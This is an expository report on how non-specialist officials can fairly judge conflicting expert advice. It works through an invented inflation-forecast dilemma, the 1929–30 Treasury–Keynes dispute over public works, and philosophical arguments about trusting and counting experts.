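# How non-specialist officials judge specialist evidence, and when they can do so fairly

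## Why officials must judge claims they cannot check

A generalist official is a minister, civil servant, regulator or judge who must decide a technical question without training in the field. A specialist is someone trained in that field, inside or outside government. The official has the authority to decide but usually cannot tell whether the specialist's claims are true by examining them.

Specialists are experts only in their own fields. Mills, in *The Role of Judgment and Deliberation in Science-Based Policy*, points out that a molecular biologist is a non-expert in nuclear physics. Similarly, a minister with a doctorate in economics may be a specialist on inflation but not on vaccines.

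Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, finds this old problem in Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. But officials now face it far more often. According to *Expertise and public policy*, a guide from Australia's Parliamentary Library (Thomas and Buckmaster, 2013), the Australian House of Representatives considered fewer than 30 pieces of legislation a year in its first five years, and an average of 220 a year between 2008 and 2012. The early laws had technical passages (an Act of 1901 describes distillation in some detail), but most members could follow them. By 2012 the subjects included greenhouse gas storage and nuclear terrorism. After the swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976, Joseph Califano, the US health secretary, also asked how lay officials should decide in such conditions.

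### One minister, two forecasts

Suppose a health minister, a lawyer by training, must settle next year's pay offer to nurses by the end of the month. She is considering a 3 per cent rise, which would leave nurses better off if prices rise by 2 per cent. If prices rise by 4 per cent, their pay will buy less, and the union has promised to strike over any such real cut. Two economists advise her, both with good degrees and twenty years of forecasting experience. Reed expects inflation of 2 per cent at the end of 2027, because unemployment is above 5 per cent and employers don't need to bid up wages. Shah expects 4 per cent, because households have got used to rising prices and will press for large pay rises whatever the unemployment rate.

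The case is invented, but the gap between the two economists is realistic. In HM Treasury's *Forecasts for the UK economy August 2026* (2026), a monthly comparison of independent forecasts, predictions of consumer price inflation for the last quarter of 2027 range from 1.6 to 4.1 per cent. Most are near the average of 2.3 and only one is above 3.1, so forecasts like Shah's are much rarer than forecasts like Reed's. Whether that should count against Shah is a separate question. Predictions of government borrowing in 2027–28 range from £83.1 billion to £144.0 billion.

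Deference means accepting a specialist's conclusion because of who holds it, without assessing the argument. The minister could defer to a single economist, but she cannot defer to both Reed and Shah, because they contradict each other. As Goldman observes, a general presumption in favour of believing what people tell us does not help in such a case. She needs some reason to prefer one economist to the other.

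### Three questions in one piece of advice

Suppose Shah's memo ends by advising her to offer 4.5 per cent. This recommendation contains answers to three questions: what is true, how sure anyone can be of it, and what should be done. Training in economics is relevant to all three questions but does not settle them all.

Specialist training helps most with the question of what is true. An economist knows which data exist, how wages have responded to unemployment in the past and which explanations have already failed. But some questions of fact cannot be settled by any amount of training. In his 1972 paper *Science and Trans-Science*, the physicist Weinberg used the term "trans-scientific" for questions that can be stated in the language of science but that science cannot answer. His best-known example concerns radiation. If a dose of 150 millirems, close to the yearly limit then in force,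 raised the mutation rate in mice by half of one per cent, an experimenter would need about eight billion mice to detect the increase directly at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A correspondent of the journal *Minerva*, in a reply also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that Weinberg had mixed together questions that science can never answer and questions that it cannot answer yet. The distinction matters to an official, who may have reason to wait for an answer only if science could eventually provide one.

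Judging how certain an estimate is also depends partly on specialist knowledge, since one must know a field to know where its estimates are weak. But specialists are not reliable judges of their own reliability. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports a study of 16,559 economic forecasts made since 1968, in which the forecasters had 53 per cent confidence in their accuracy and were right 23 per cent of the time. When they were certain, they were right about two times in three. Overconfidence seems to grow as forecasters look further ahead. Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024) describes the economist Marco Del Negro's analysis of American forecasts from 1982 to 2022. He found forecasters fairly accurate about the near term but overconfident about a year or two ahead, the period that matters for the nurses.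 The minister therefore has a reason to trust both of her economists less than they trust themselves, though she still cannot tell which is nearer the truth. She could perhaps look for an offer that would be acceptable to her whichever is right, such as 3 per cent with a further payment if inflation passes an agreed level.

Training does least to settle the question of what should be done. In 1996 Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998), in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*, surveyed specialists in labour and public economics at 40 leading American research universities. They asked for opinions on 13 policy proposals, numerical estimates of the relevant economic quantities, and the respondents' values on matters such as redistribution. Only one proposal, a higher petrol tax, drew a strong consensus. The economists' positions on policy usually followed their values more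 closely than their estimates. For example, the median labour economist thought that a 10 per cent rise in the minimum wage would reduce teenage employment by 1 per cent, in line with a standard figure in the literature. Yet opinion on raising it was divided. On a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly favour), the average view was 53, and half of the replies lay below 37 or above 76.

Only 39 per cent of the labour economists replied to the survey, and individual estimates varied a good deal around the median. Fuchs and colleagues also chose which quantities to count as relevant, so some apparent differences of values may be factual disagreements that they did not ask about. Still, the result fits the nurses' case well enough. Shah's 4.5 per cent rests on a forecast and on the view that a strike would be worse than an overspent budget, and Shah has no special authority on the second.

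In much the same way, Weinberg broke down the American debate over building a supersonic airliner. He thought the link between stronger sunlight and skin cancer was settled science. The effect of the engines' exhaust on the ozone layer was part science and part trans-science, and he thought a hearing with opposing witnesses might help clarify it. Whether to build the aircraft was a political question. Advisers do not always separate their answers this way, and nobody requires them to. The British Ecological Society's *Principles on Scientific Advice to Government Published* quotes a 2009 British draft under which advisers were to make clear whether they were giving evidence or advice, and to state their level of confidence. The final text, the UK Government's *Principles of scientific advice to government* (2010), includes neither provision, only that advisers should make clear in what capacity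 they are speaking.

### Minister, policy official, regulator, judge

A minister often has only days to reach a decision, and must make many others in that time. She has staff to help. In Britain a department has its own chief scientific adviser, and the UK Government's *Guidance for government Chief Scientific Advisers and their officials* describes a Government Office for Science that supports the chief adviser to the whole government. The 2010 principles, which followed the dismissal of David Nutt as the government's chief adviser on drugs, require the government to explain its policy decisions publicly, especially when they depart from scientific advice. They also recognise that science is only part of what a government must consider, so a minister may overrule her advisers without breaching the principles.

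The policy official who prepares the choice for the minister usually has more time than she does, and more contact with the specialists. In guidelines for departments issued the same year, the UK Government told such officials to identify early which issues need scientific advice, and to draw on a wide range of sources where there is uncertainty. Much of this official's reasoning goes to the minister in a private paper, so a bad summary can do damage before anyone outside the department sees it.

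Regulators tend to have the most time and the most technical help. Weinberg describes how the staff of the US Atomic Energy Commission put every nuclear reactor application through a thorough technical review before the public hearing, a process many applicants found painfully slow. Regulators must also account for their decisions. In its *Statement of implementation*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive adopted the government's guidelines for its own work, including the duties to publish evidence and explain decisions.

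A judge works under tighter rules. The parties choose the experts, the judge has few or no technically trained staff, and a trial leaves little room for private research. The judge also cannot postpone a decision until the science improves. But the law sets some of the tests for evidence. Goldman recounts that from 1923 American courts admitted scientific testimony only if its basis had "gained general acceptance" in its field. Since the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision of 1993, general acceptance has been one of four criteria, which also include peer review. A judge must normally give reasons for a decision, and a higher court may overturn it.

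### What makes an evaluation fair

Nobody can require a lawyer to know next year's inflation, so she must be able to meet any standard for her conduct without knowing it. In this report, an evaluation is fair if it passes three tests.

The official must apply the same standard of proof to every side. If the minister asks Shah for a record of past errors, she must ask Reed for one as well. She can easily fail to do this without noticing, because people tend to question a forecast more when they dislike it.

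The minister must judge Shah's forecast on the evidence, not on the conclusion she wants. The forecast would put her department over budget, which gives her a good reason to care whether it is right but no reason to think it wrong. The British principles come close to this test where they forbid government to prejudge independent advice and require it to represent the evidence accurately when it explains a decision. The minister can still refuse the 4.5 per cent because she cannot afford it, provided she gives that as her reason and does not present it as doubt about the forecast.

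Finally, the specialist must have a chance to answer. The minister's objection may rest on a misunderstanding that Shah could quickly clear up. Under the British principles, a minister inclined to reject a scientific committee's advice should normally meet its chair before the final decision, while the chair's answer can still affect it.

She can pass these tests without following the economics. Deferring to Reed would be fair if she had chosen whom to trust by criteria that she applied equally to Shah, and had let Shah reply. She could still be wrong. Suppose she compares both economists' past forecasts, puts the objections of each to the other, and sides with Reed because Reed has the better record and replies. Then a war closes a shipping route, energy prices jump, and inflation reaches 4 per cent. She could also reach the right answer unfairly, if she never opened Shah's memo because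 her budget assumes 2 per cent, and inflation turned out to be 2 per cent. She would probably do the same next year, when the convenient figure may be false.

A single outcome is poor evidence of how well an official judged, but a long run of outcomes is better. If fair officials were wrong as often as unfair ones, fairness would have little value beyond courtesy. Experiments are needed to test whether fairness makes officials more accurate.

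### What an outsider can check

How much the minister can judge for herself depends on what the two memos contain. Goldman divides the statements in an expert's argument into esoteric ones, which belong to the field and which only people in it can assess, and exoteric ones, which an outsider may be able to check. The statement that unemployment is above 5 per cent is exoteric, since she can look it up. The statement that unemployment at this level will hold wages down even when households expect high inflation is esoteric, because she understands every word but cannot tell whether it is true. Goldman distinguishes this case from statements that an outsider cannot assess because the vocabulary is unfamiliar. The plainly worded statement is arguably more dangerous, because she can understand it without realising that she cannot assess it.

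An official may be unable to judge the evidence even if she examines it herself. Mills borrows an example from the physicist Pierre Duhem, in which a visitor to a laboratory sees an iron bar swing back and forth while a mirror attached to it moves a spot of light along a ruler. The physicist is using the spot of light to measure the electrical resistance of a coil, but the visitor must already know some physics to recognize it as a measurement.

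Some claims that only specialists can assess now will also become easy for anyone to check later. Goldman's example is the prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, which takes an astronomer to assess today but which anyone there will be able to check on the day. Economic forecasts can also be checked once the forecast period has passed, as the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official forecaster, does for 2024–25 in its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026). By early 2028 the minister will know whether Reed or Shah was closer, but she has to make her offer this month and can use only forecasts that can already be checked against results. Other claims can't be tested in any useful time. Weinberg mentions estimates that put the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at about one in ten million per reactor per year; checking that by observation would require running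 a thousand reactors for ten thousand years.

There are, then, two ways for her to go about it. Direct assessment means judging a claim by examining its premises and whether they support the conclusion. She does this if she notices that Reed's own table contains years in which unemployment and inflation were both high, and asks why next year should be different. Indirect assessment means judging a claim by the reliability of the people who make it, as when she looks up how close each economist came over the past decade. (Goldman uses "indirect" more narrowly, for inferring from the way experts conduct a debate which of them knows more. The wider sense is more useful for officials, who seldom get to watch one.)

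Goldman expects little from direct assessment when experts conflict. Many of the premises are esoteric, and even when an outsider can accept them, she is badly placed to judge how strongly they support the conclusion. The philosopher John Hardwig had gone further and called a layperson's reliance on an expert necessarily blind. Goldman thinks this is too pessimistic. The minister may lack Reed's reasons for expecting 2 per cent but still have her own reasons for believing that Reed's are good. Goldman lists five sources of evidence that might give her such reasons.

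Writers have given four main answers to what she should do. The first is that a capable generalist can test the argument itself by asking what each step rests on and whether the conclusion follows. The second is that she can judge only the experts, so she should try to find out which of them deserves belief. The third is that she should judge the procedure that produced the advice, for instance by asking whether critics had a proper chance to challenge it. The fourth is that government should employ its own specialists, who can check Reed and Shah's claims for her.

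## The view that a capable generalist can test the argument

On one view, the minister can judge Reed and Shah without learning economics if she is intelligent, has a clear memo from each of them and questions both. This belief shaped how Britain chose its senior officials for about a century. People usually trace it to Stafford Northcote and Charles Trevelyan's 1854 report on the civil service.

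### The ideal of the all-rounder

Northcote and Trevelyan wanted examinations to replace patronage. *The Civil Service University*, a Spectator article of February 1855, summarises their plan for a higher and a lower class of public servant, examinations (chiefly for the higher class) and a year's probation. According to the Civil Service's *Timeless values in an age of change* (2015), competitive examination became the main way into the service only about fifteen years later.

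Northcote and Trevelyan saw possible advantages in newer subjects such as geography and political economy, and did not ask for officials who had studied nothing relevant to their work. Thomas Macaulay, reporting in the same year on recruitment for India, praised young men from Oxford and Cambridge whose studies had nothing to do with their future careers. The Fulton Committee's *The Civil Service* (1968), a report hostile to the whole tradition, suggests that people lost sight of this difference as the two services grew. The ideal that remained was the "all-rounder", whom critics called the "amateur".

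Later admirers of the 1854 report have tended to praise it for leading to a permanent and politically disinterested civil service. The historian Peter Hennessy called it the nineteenth century's greatest governing gift to the twentieth for this reason, in a line quoted in a catalogue by the dealer Richard Ford Manuscripts. Neither permanence nor honesty, though valuable, helps an official tell a good forecast from a bad one.

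A better defence is that specialist advice can go wrong at a point where special knowledge plays no part. The minister can notice that two premises of Shah's memo contradict each other without understanding every premise, and one contradiction is reason enough to send it back. So she is better placed to find faults than to certify that there are none. She also knows things the economists don't. A pay offer has to fit the law, the department's budget and the mood of the union, and while nobody is a specialist in all three, she has had to deal with them together before. Goldman's doubts about direct assessment concern esoteric premises and how strongly they support a conclusion, but many faults are of other kinds.

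### What an outsider can test

The minister can first check whether Shah's memo is consistent. Shah expects workers to press for large pay rises whatever the level of unemployment. If she later predicts smaller pay settlements because unemployment is rising, she has to give up one claim or explain how both can be true.

A generalist official can easily check arithmetic, though busy people often skip it. If a department spends £20 billion a year on nurses' pay, a 4.5 per cent rise costs £300 million more than a 3 per cent rise. The official can work this out by hand and see that a memo putting the difference at £200 million is wrong.

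Unstated assumptions take more effort to find. Reed argues from unemployment to wages to prices, which assumes that nothing else will push prices up much. She doesn't need a theory of inflation to ask him about imported energy. She can also compare the advice with similar cases. If the department has made an offer below inflation before, she can check its files to see whether the nurses went on strike, and ask what has changed since.

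Her experience of government counts for most when she asks whether a proposal is practicable. A basic rise with a further payment if inflation passes an agreed level may look sensible to both economists, and she may know that the payroll office would need a year to arrange it. Finally, she can ask whether the conclusion answers her question. She needs to know how much prices will rise over the period that the pay award covers. Reed and Shah have forecast inflation at the end of 2027, which may be quite different. (Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the swine flu affair for Califano, drew up questions of their own for officials to put to experts.)

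A forecast can pass all of these tests and still be false. If it fails a test, it may need only a small correction, which is a practical reason to let the specialist reply.

### The dispute over public works

In 1925 Britain returned to the gold standard, under which the Bank of England had to exchange pounds for gold at a fixed rate. The Bank kept interest rates high to stop gold from leaving the country. High rates discouraged firms from borrowing to invest, and unemployment persisted. *The Director of Financial Enquiries* (Gaukroger, 2008), a study of the Treasury economist Ralph Hawtrey, uses the department's files to reconstruct the quarrel that followed.

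In March 1929 David Lloyd George's Liberal Party promised to bring unemployment down sharply within a year. In a pamphlet, it proposed to employ 600,000 men for two years on public works at a cost of £250 million. The government would borrow the money and recover most of it from the proceeds of the works, so tax rates would not need to rise. In May the economists John Maynard Keynes and Hubert Henderson published a pamphlet supporting the plan, in which they pointed out that the state had paid £500 million in unemployment benefit since 1921 and had nothing to show for it.

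Keynes had made the central argument in the *Evening Standard* the summer before. Men and machines were idle, and the country was saving more than it used at home. If the government borrowed those savings and spent them on works, it would employ resources that would otherwise go to waste. The men would earn wages, the makers of building materials would earn profits, and the Exchequer would pay less in benefit and collect more tax. Lower interest rates might have encouraged private firms to do some of this borrowing and spending, but Keynes feared that cutting rates would drive gold abroad and endanger the gold standard.

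Winston Churchill, then chancellor, gave the Treasury's reply in his Budget speech of April 1929. The Treasury argued that a government borrowing for public works competes with private firms for the same savings. This raises interest rates, so some firms abandon their projects, and the jobs lost there offset those gained in road-building. Churchill concluded that state borrowing and spending could, as a general rule, create very little extra employment and none that was permanent.

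The two sides disagreed about what would otherwise have happened to the money. The Liberal plan proposed spending £125 million a year to create 600,000 jobs. If other spending supports as many jobs per pound, the net gain in jobs falls in proportion to the share of the money diverted from that spending.

| Other spending displaced | Net new spending | Jobs lost elsewhere | Net new jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
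| None | £125 million | None | 600,000 |
| £50 million (partial) | £75 million | 240,000 | 360,000 |
| £125 million (full) | None | 600,000 | None |

An outsider can easily follow this table, but would find it much harder to tell which row describes Britain in 1929. The Treasury's officials relied on Hawtrey for that.

### What the officials made of Hawtrey

Hawtrey had studied mathematics at Cambridge and taught himself economics while working at the Treasury. In a 1925 article he had asked when public works could reduce unemployment. If the banks create no new credit, he argued, people who lend to the government must spend less on something else, unless there is a depression and the loan draws out idle money. If the banks do create new credit, the works will provide jobs, but the same credit would provide them without any works, so he called the works "a piece of ritual". He concluded that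 public works would displace an equal amount of other spending only in a country where credit could not grow and no money lay idle.

Hawtrey's colleagues used his conclusion and paid little attention to its conditions. P. J. Grigg, Churchill's private secretary, told Churchill in a single letter that the argument looked unimpeachable and that the article was extremely obscure. Frederick Leith-Ross, the deputy controller of finance, admitted that he could not trace the indirect effects of public works, and hoped that Hawtrey, who was at Harvard that year, had cleared them up. These two capable generalists were deferring to Hawtrey, whether or not they realised it, because they were preparing the chancellor to defend an argument they had not been able to follow.

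Leith-Ross had handled a simpler question no better. Keynes wrote in 1928 that labour costs had not changed in three years. Leith-Ross thought that wages had fallen substantially, and sensibly asked Hawtrey. Hawtrey replied that the statistician Arthur Bowley's published index of wages had hardly moved since 1924, and that Keynes was also right about savings. Leith-Ross kept his opinion anyway. His note to Churchill a few days later ignored the index and mentioned the miners, whose wages had indeed dropped.

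When Hawtrey came back in the summer of 1929, he calculated the effects of the Liberal plan. He assumed the £125 million loan would attract savings that would otherwise have gone abroad. Less gold would then leave Britain, so the banks could safely lend more until extra spending on imports had used up the difference. By his estimate, each extra £100 million of national income would send £44 million abroad, nearly all of it to pay for imports. Income could therefore rise by £284 million (125 divided by 0.44) before the country was losing more gold than at the start. The works accounted for £125 million of this and other trade for £159 million. Hawtrey, the Treasury's own economist, had thus calculated that the plan could raise incomes by more than its cost. He still opposed it because he thought borrowing abroad to strengthen the gold reserves would permit the same expansion of credit with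 less trouble.

A patient reader with no training in economics could have tested that memorandum. Gaukroger found an apparent arithmetic error, £35 million where the method gives £38 million. A more serious weakness is Hawtrey's assumption that British producers would supply only a quarter of the extra demand for internationally tradable goods. If they supplied half, the same method allows income to rise by about £408 million. A reader can see that the answer depends heavily on this share without knowing which share is correct.

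The officials did sometimes read Hawtrey in this way. Two weeks later he suggested a different scheme, in which the government would sell long-term bonds and use the money to repay its short-term debt to the banks. The banks would then have to find other borrowers. Sir Richard Hopkins, the career official in charge of Treasury finance, underlined the word "if" twice where Hawtrey supposed that the bonds would attract money bound for overseas. Leith-Ross asked in the margin whether the banks might not simply lend abroad. That autumn Otto Niemeyer replied for the Bank of England, and his main objection was much like Hopkins's, that only high interest rates would keep that money at home. Hopkins, who had no training in the subject, had found the weak step in a difficult argument.

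Niemeyer also entered the civil service by examination. According to *Keynes and Australia* (2000), he came first in 1906 and took the Treasury post that would otherwise have gone to Keynes, who came second. He later gave Churchill the arguments for returning to the gold standard, a decision Keynes considered the root of the unemployment. The examination had selected two very able men who disagreed about the largest economic decision of the decade.

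### Hopkins before the Macmillan Committee

In 1929 Philip Snowden, Churchill's Labour successor, set up an inquiry into banking, finance and credit, chaired by the lawyer Hugh Macmillan. Keynes was a member. According to *Interlude* (2012), by the end of 1930 he had questioned the committee's witnesses and given it eight days of private evidence himself.

Hawtrey appeared before the committee in April 1930 as an economist, not as a spokesman for the Treasury. He maintained that lower interest rates after 1925 would have cured unemployment. Keynes asked him to imagine a man who weighs ten stone and ought to weigh twelve. Proving that an extra biscuit a day would make him heavier doesn't prove that he would reach twelve stone. A generalist could well raise the same objection, since advisers often show that a measure works in the right direction but say little about the size of its effect.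 Hawtrey answered with figures for American prices, but the committee remained sceptical.

Hopkins gave his main evidence on public works on 22 May. He had Hawtrey's memoranda from the previous year, and Hawtrey had since read the transcript of Keynes's private evidence and written a paper on Keynes's theory for the Treasury. The Treasury therefore had a specialist's account of what Keynes, its questioner, believed, but Hopkins made little open use of it.

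He began by complaining that people had summarised the Treasury view inaccurately. The Treasury accepted, he said, that the state should build roads and houses. How much it should build was a question of degree, and officials ought to examine the economic case for each scheme before starting it. He then disputed the promise that the works could be done quickly. A new road runs through gardens and cottages, engineers who know the district must plan it, and somebody must recruit and house the labourers. If the government hurried, he said, it would turn the public against the works and be unable to raise the money.

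Keynes saw that this was a different argument from the one he had come to defeat. He asked Hopkins whether the Treasury believed that public works were useless against unemployment, or only that good schemes were hard to find. Hopkins said the first view "goes much too far". Keynes had understood the Treasury to hold that any capital for works must come out of other uses, and Hopkins called that too rigid as well. Keynes asked where they differed, then, and Hopkins answered that the capital had to come from somewhere. Keynes objected that this was equally true of good and bad schemes. Hopkins replied that a scheme the public disliked might persuade investors to send their money abroad. The historian Roger Middleton later called this "psychological crowding out", meaning that the works displace private investment by damaging confidence, even if there are savings to spare. When Keynes said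 that foreign investment could not grow unless exports did, Hopkins agreed, but added that the strain on the exchange rate could still grow.

Keynes said of the Treasury view, "It bends so much that I find difficulty in getting hold of it". He then pressed Hopkins about the return that a scheme must earn, and got him to lower it from 5 per cent to 4 and then to 3. At the end Macmillan declared a "drawn battle".

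### Whether Hopkins was right

Donald Winch, a historian of economic thought, wrote in 1969 that he could not see how anyone reading the exchange could call it a draw. Gaukroger agrees that Keynes scored more points, but thinks Hopkins won on strategy, because he moved the argument from the total level of unemployment to the merits of particular schemes, where Keynes's economics gave him less of an advantage. That seems a fair judgement of the contest. But Hopkins defended the Treasury partly by giving up the position Churchill had announced a year earlier, and anyone who applied the test of consistency to the Treasury would have noticed.

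His success as a witness is poor evidence that he was right about the economy. Most of the committee seems to have agreed with him at the time. According to WordDisk's encyclopaedia entry *Macmillan Committee*, the committee decided that public works were not the answer, although some members signed an addendum in favour of them.

Over the following years Keynes strengthened his case with the multiplier: money spent on public works becomes income for people who then spend part of it again. In the middle row of the table, net new spending is £75 million. If those who receive it spend half of it on British goods, and those who receive that do the same, and so on, total spending comes to £150 million. The multiplier makes partial displacement look much less damaging to the case for works, but it does not by itself refute the Treasury, because if displacement is complete there is no new spending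 to multiply.

Few economists now defend full displacement as a general rule. It requires that credit cannot expand and that no savings lie idle, as Hawtrey had said in 1925, and the second condition is least likely to hold in a slump. The usual account was long that Keynes had understood the remedy while the Treasury clung to obsolete theory. Gaukroger cites the historian Alan Booth, who in 1989 called both claims dubious.

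The Liberal plan is harder to judge, because no British government carried it out. Hopkins's doubts about speed were reasonable, given that Lloyd George had promised results within a year. The gold standard was a further obstacle, since extra spending draws in imports, which drain gold reserves. The Macmillan Committee (1931) rejected devaluation, but Britain had to leave gold about two months after its report. Leaving removed both that obstacle and Keynes's main objection to cutting interest rates instead.

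Hopkins was probably right about the practical difficulties. He was wrong if he believed that displacement would cancel most of the benefit, but it is hard to tell whether he did. The ministers of 1930 needed to know whether public works would reduce unemployment, and a witness who discusses which schemes are good has answered a different question. Hopkins's general ability made him very difficult to corner, but it did not necessarily make him a good judge of the effect on unemployment.

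### Do-it-yourself economics

The most direct attack on the generalist's judgement in economics came from David Henderson (not the Henderson who wrote with Keynes). He knew officials well. CEI's profile *David Henderson* lists posts as an economic adviser in the Treasury and chief economist of the Ministry of Aviation, before he became head of economics at the OECD, the Paris-based organisation of richer countries. In 1985 he gave the BBC's Reith Lectures, which came out as a book the next year.

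Keynes had claimed that economists' ideas rule the world more than vested interests do. Henderson, in *Innocence and Design*, accepted that ideas have this power but denied that they always come from economists. Over large areas of policy, ministers, officials and the public rely on what he called do-it-yourself economics, beliefs that people hold without having studied the subject and that hardly change from one generation to the next. He thought economists had given this too little attention because they concentrated on macroeconomics, the study of inflation, unemployment and the economy as a whole, which had left much else to intuition.

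One of Henderson's examples was British nuclear power. In his third lecture, *Needs, Centralism & Autarchy*, he connected it with centralism, the belief that government should make an industry's main choices, and with essentialism, the belief that some goods are so necessary that their cost hardly matters. In *Orthodox Economists versus the People*, he discussed trade, where governments everywhere intervene to promote particular industries or assert national identity. Economists have mostly criticized such measures, but they appeal to many other people.

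Henderson later described a purer case in *The continuing power of intuitive or do-it-yourself economics (DIYE)*, an article for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London. Australia banned iron ore exports for many years. By his account, no business or other interest lay behind the ban. Officials assumed that the country had a strictly limited amount of ore and inferred that they should reserve it for Australians. But a country's known reserves depend on how hard companies have looked for ore, and a company that can't sell abroad has less reason to look.

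The best reply to Henderson is that these officials were supplying an argument rather than testing one. Someone could have found the flaw by asking what the estimate of Australia's ore was based on, and whether it would stay the same if exports were legal. Those questions require no economics beyond the idea that people search harder for what they can sell. Questioning a specialist's memo is a more modest task than designing a trade policy from common sense, and Hopkins's pencil marks on Hawtrey's scheme suggest that a generalist can do it well.

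The reply is good, but it assumes that officials question familiar ideas as closely as strange ones. Hawtrey's scheme looked odd to Hopkins and Leith-Ross, so they went through it line by line. Leith-Ross's belief that wages had fallen did not seem odd to him, and he kept it despite an index that contradicted it. He also dismissed Keynes's proposal to encourage local building projects as the principle on which the Soviet government was working. The comparison shows what he disliked about the proposal, but not whether it would create jobs.

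Training in economics would not always have solved the officials' problem either. Keynes and Hawtrey, both economists of high standing, gave the Treasury opposite advice on public works, and someone still had to choose between them. On trade, however, economists agree with one another far more than with the public, so an official who trusts her common sense may never learn that there is a case against it.

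## The view that officials can judge only the experts

Hopkins found the weak step in Hawtrey's scheme, but he could not work out how many jobs a road-building programme would create. Officials often cannot answer such questions themselves, and some philosophers and lawyers conclude that they should then stop judging the argument and decide which expert to believe.

### Hardwig's blind trust

Hardwig set out his claim that lay trust is blind in papers of 1985 and 1991. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of his beliefs, he wrote, but not for all of them, because life is too short. He held that a layperson can rationally believe an expert even if she could not do the expert's research or understand the evidence. (In the 1991 paper, Goldman notes, Hardwig first wrote "at least partially blind" and then dropped the qualification.)

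Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, explains what follows from Hardwig's claim. If the minister trusts Reed and Reed has good grounds for his forecast, she gains knowledge from him, but she is lucky to have trusted the right economist.

Goldman uses an example to show that she can have reasons of her own for trusting Reed. A driver rests in a parked car with his eyes shut while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. The driver has reason to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Similarly, a juror who did not see a crime can ask whether a witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. Goldman suggests similar checks on people whose claims rest on training: how they argue, how many others agree with them, what qualifications and appraisals they have, what interests they have, and how often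 they have been right.

### Doing better in an argument

Suppose the minister has Reed and Shah debate for an hour. Reed responds whenever Shah offers evidence, but Shah leaves most of Reed's points unanswered. The minister cannot tell whether Reed's answers are true, but Goldman thinks she may still treat this difference as a sign that Reed knows more about inflation.

She would be inferring that Reed argued well because he knows more, and that his greater knowledge makes him more likely to be correct. Either inference can fail. Reed may just have had this argument more often, and the better economist can still be wrong about next year.

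Suppose the question is whether inflation will exceed 3 per cent. Reed gets such questions right 80 per cent of the time and Shah 70 per cent, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, either Reed is right and Shah is wrong (0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24) or Shah is right and Reed is wrong (0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14). Reed is therefore right in 63 per cent of their disagreements. Even if the minister could tell for certain from the debate that Reed was the better economist, she would still have more than one chance in three of being wrong when she sided with him.

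A debate will rarely show with certainty which economist is better. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are a poor sign of knowledge, since a well-coached witness can give them too. The legal scholar Scott Brewer, whom he cites, thinks demeanour is least trustworthy where people pay highly for it, as they do in lawsuits. Levy expects a well-prepared debater to outshine an expert every time, unless the expert also debates well. That is probably too strong, but Macmillan thought that Hopkins, who had no training in economics, had held Keynes to a draw. The minister could ask for written answers, which would at least remove the advantage of answering quickly.

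### Counting the experts who agree

The minister could also ask how many other economists agree with each of them. Shah is heavily outnumbered in the Treasury's comparison of forecasts. How much this should count against Shah depends on how the others arrived at their forecasts.

Goldman makes the point in symbols, but numbers make it easier to follow. Suppose the minister thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that inflation will stay below 3 per cent, and Reed is right about such claims 80 per cent of the time. The chance that he will say inflation will stay below 3 per cent is then 80 per cent if it is true and 20 per cent if it is false. The first figure is four times the second, so once he has said it, her odds move from even to 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80 per cent.

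Two colleagues, each as reliable as Reed, now agree with him. If they worked independently, each one's agreement multiplies her odds by 4, bringing them to 64 to 1, or about 98 per cent. If they copied Reed, they were certain to agree with him whether he was right or wrong. The ratio of those two probabilities is 1, so her odds stay at 4 to 1.

| Who says inflation will stay below 3 per cent | Odds that it will | Probability |
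|---|---|---|
| Reed alone | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Reed and two colleagues who copied him | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Reed and one colleague who checked his reasoning | 6 to 1 | about 86% |
| Reed and two colleagues who worked independently | 64 to 1 | about 98% |

The colleague who checked Reed's reasoning agrees with him 90 per cent of the time when he is right and 60 per cent of the time when he is wrong, so the colleague's agreement multiplies the odds that Reed is right by 1.5. In general, a colleague's agreement adds weight only if the colleague was more likely to agree with Reed when Reed was right than when he was wrong. A colleague who agrees 40 per cent of the time, whether or not Reed is right, adds nothing, even though that agreement isn't automatic.

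A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. If ten economists predict low inflation because they all copied one forecast, and two predict high inflation from separate evidence, the ten count as only one source. Assuming all are equally reliable, the two multiply the odds of high inflation by 16 and the ten multiply the odds of low inflation by 4, so the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the minority. Goldman's own example is that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, they would not deserve more belief.

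The minister will find it harder to judge how independent the forecasts are than to count them. The forecasters may use the same official statistics and similar models, and they can read one another's predictions in the Treasury's monthly comparison. She could ask them which data and models they used, but Levy points out that some dependence is a normal part of good science. A biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust, and co-authors often cannot repeat one another's work. The acceptable amount of dependence varies by field, and Levy thinks only someone who knows the field can judge it. People who believe that scientists should never defer to one another may mistake ordinary practice for corruption.

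### Whether followers count for nothing

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) argues that a wholly dependent opinion can add something, and that Goldman's formal argument that it adds nothing depends on an illegitimate assumption. He also defends, with qualifications, siding with the majority of experts.

A follower's opinion can add something. Suppose the minister thinks Reed is equally likely to be a good forecaster, who is right 80 per cent of the time, or a poor one, who is right half the time. She should give his forecast a 65 per cent chance of being right. Then she learns that a colleague has adopted the forecast without checking it, having chosen to follow Reed after watching him work for years. The colleague has some evidence about Reed, though none about next year's inflation. If such a colleague would follow a good forecaster twice as often as a poor one, the odds that Reed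 is good rise to 2 to 1, and the chance that his forecast is right rises to 70 per cent.

Goldman could reply that this colleague passes his test, since someone who tends to follow good forecasters is more likely to agree with Reed when Reed is right. But the minister may not know how carefully followers choose whom to follow. And however many colleagues follow Reed, they can show at most that he is a good forecaster. Good forecasters in this example are right 80 per cent of the time, so the followers' agreement cannot justify more than 80 per cent confidence in his forecast.

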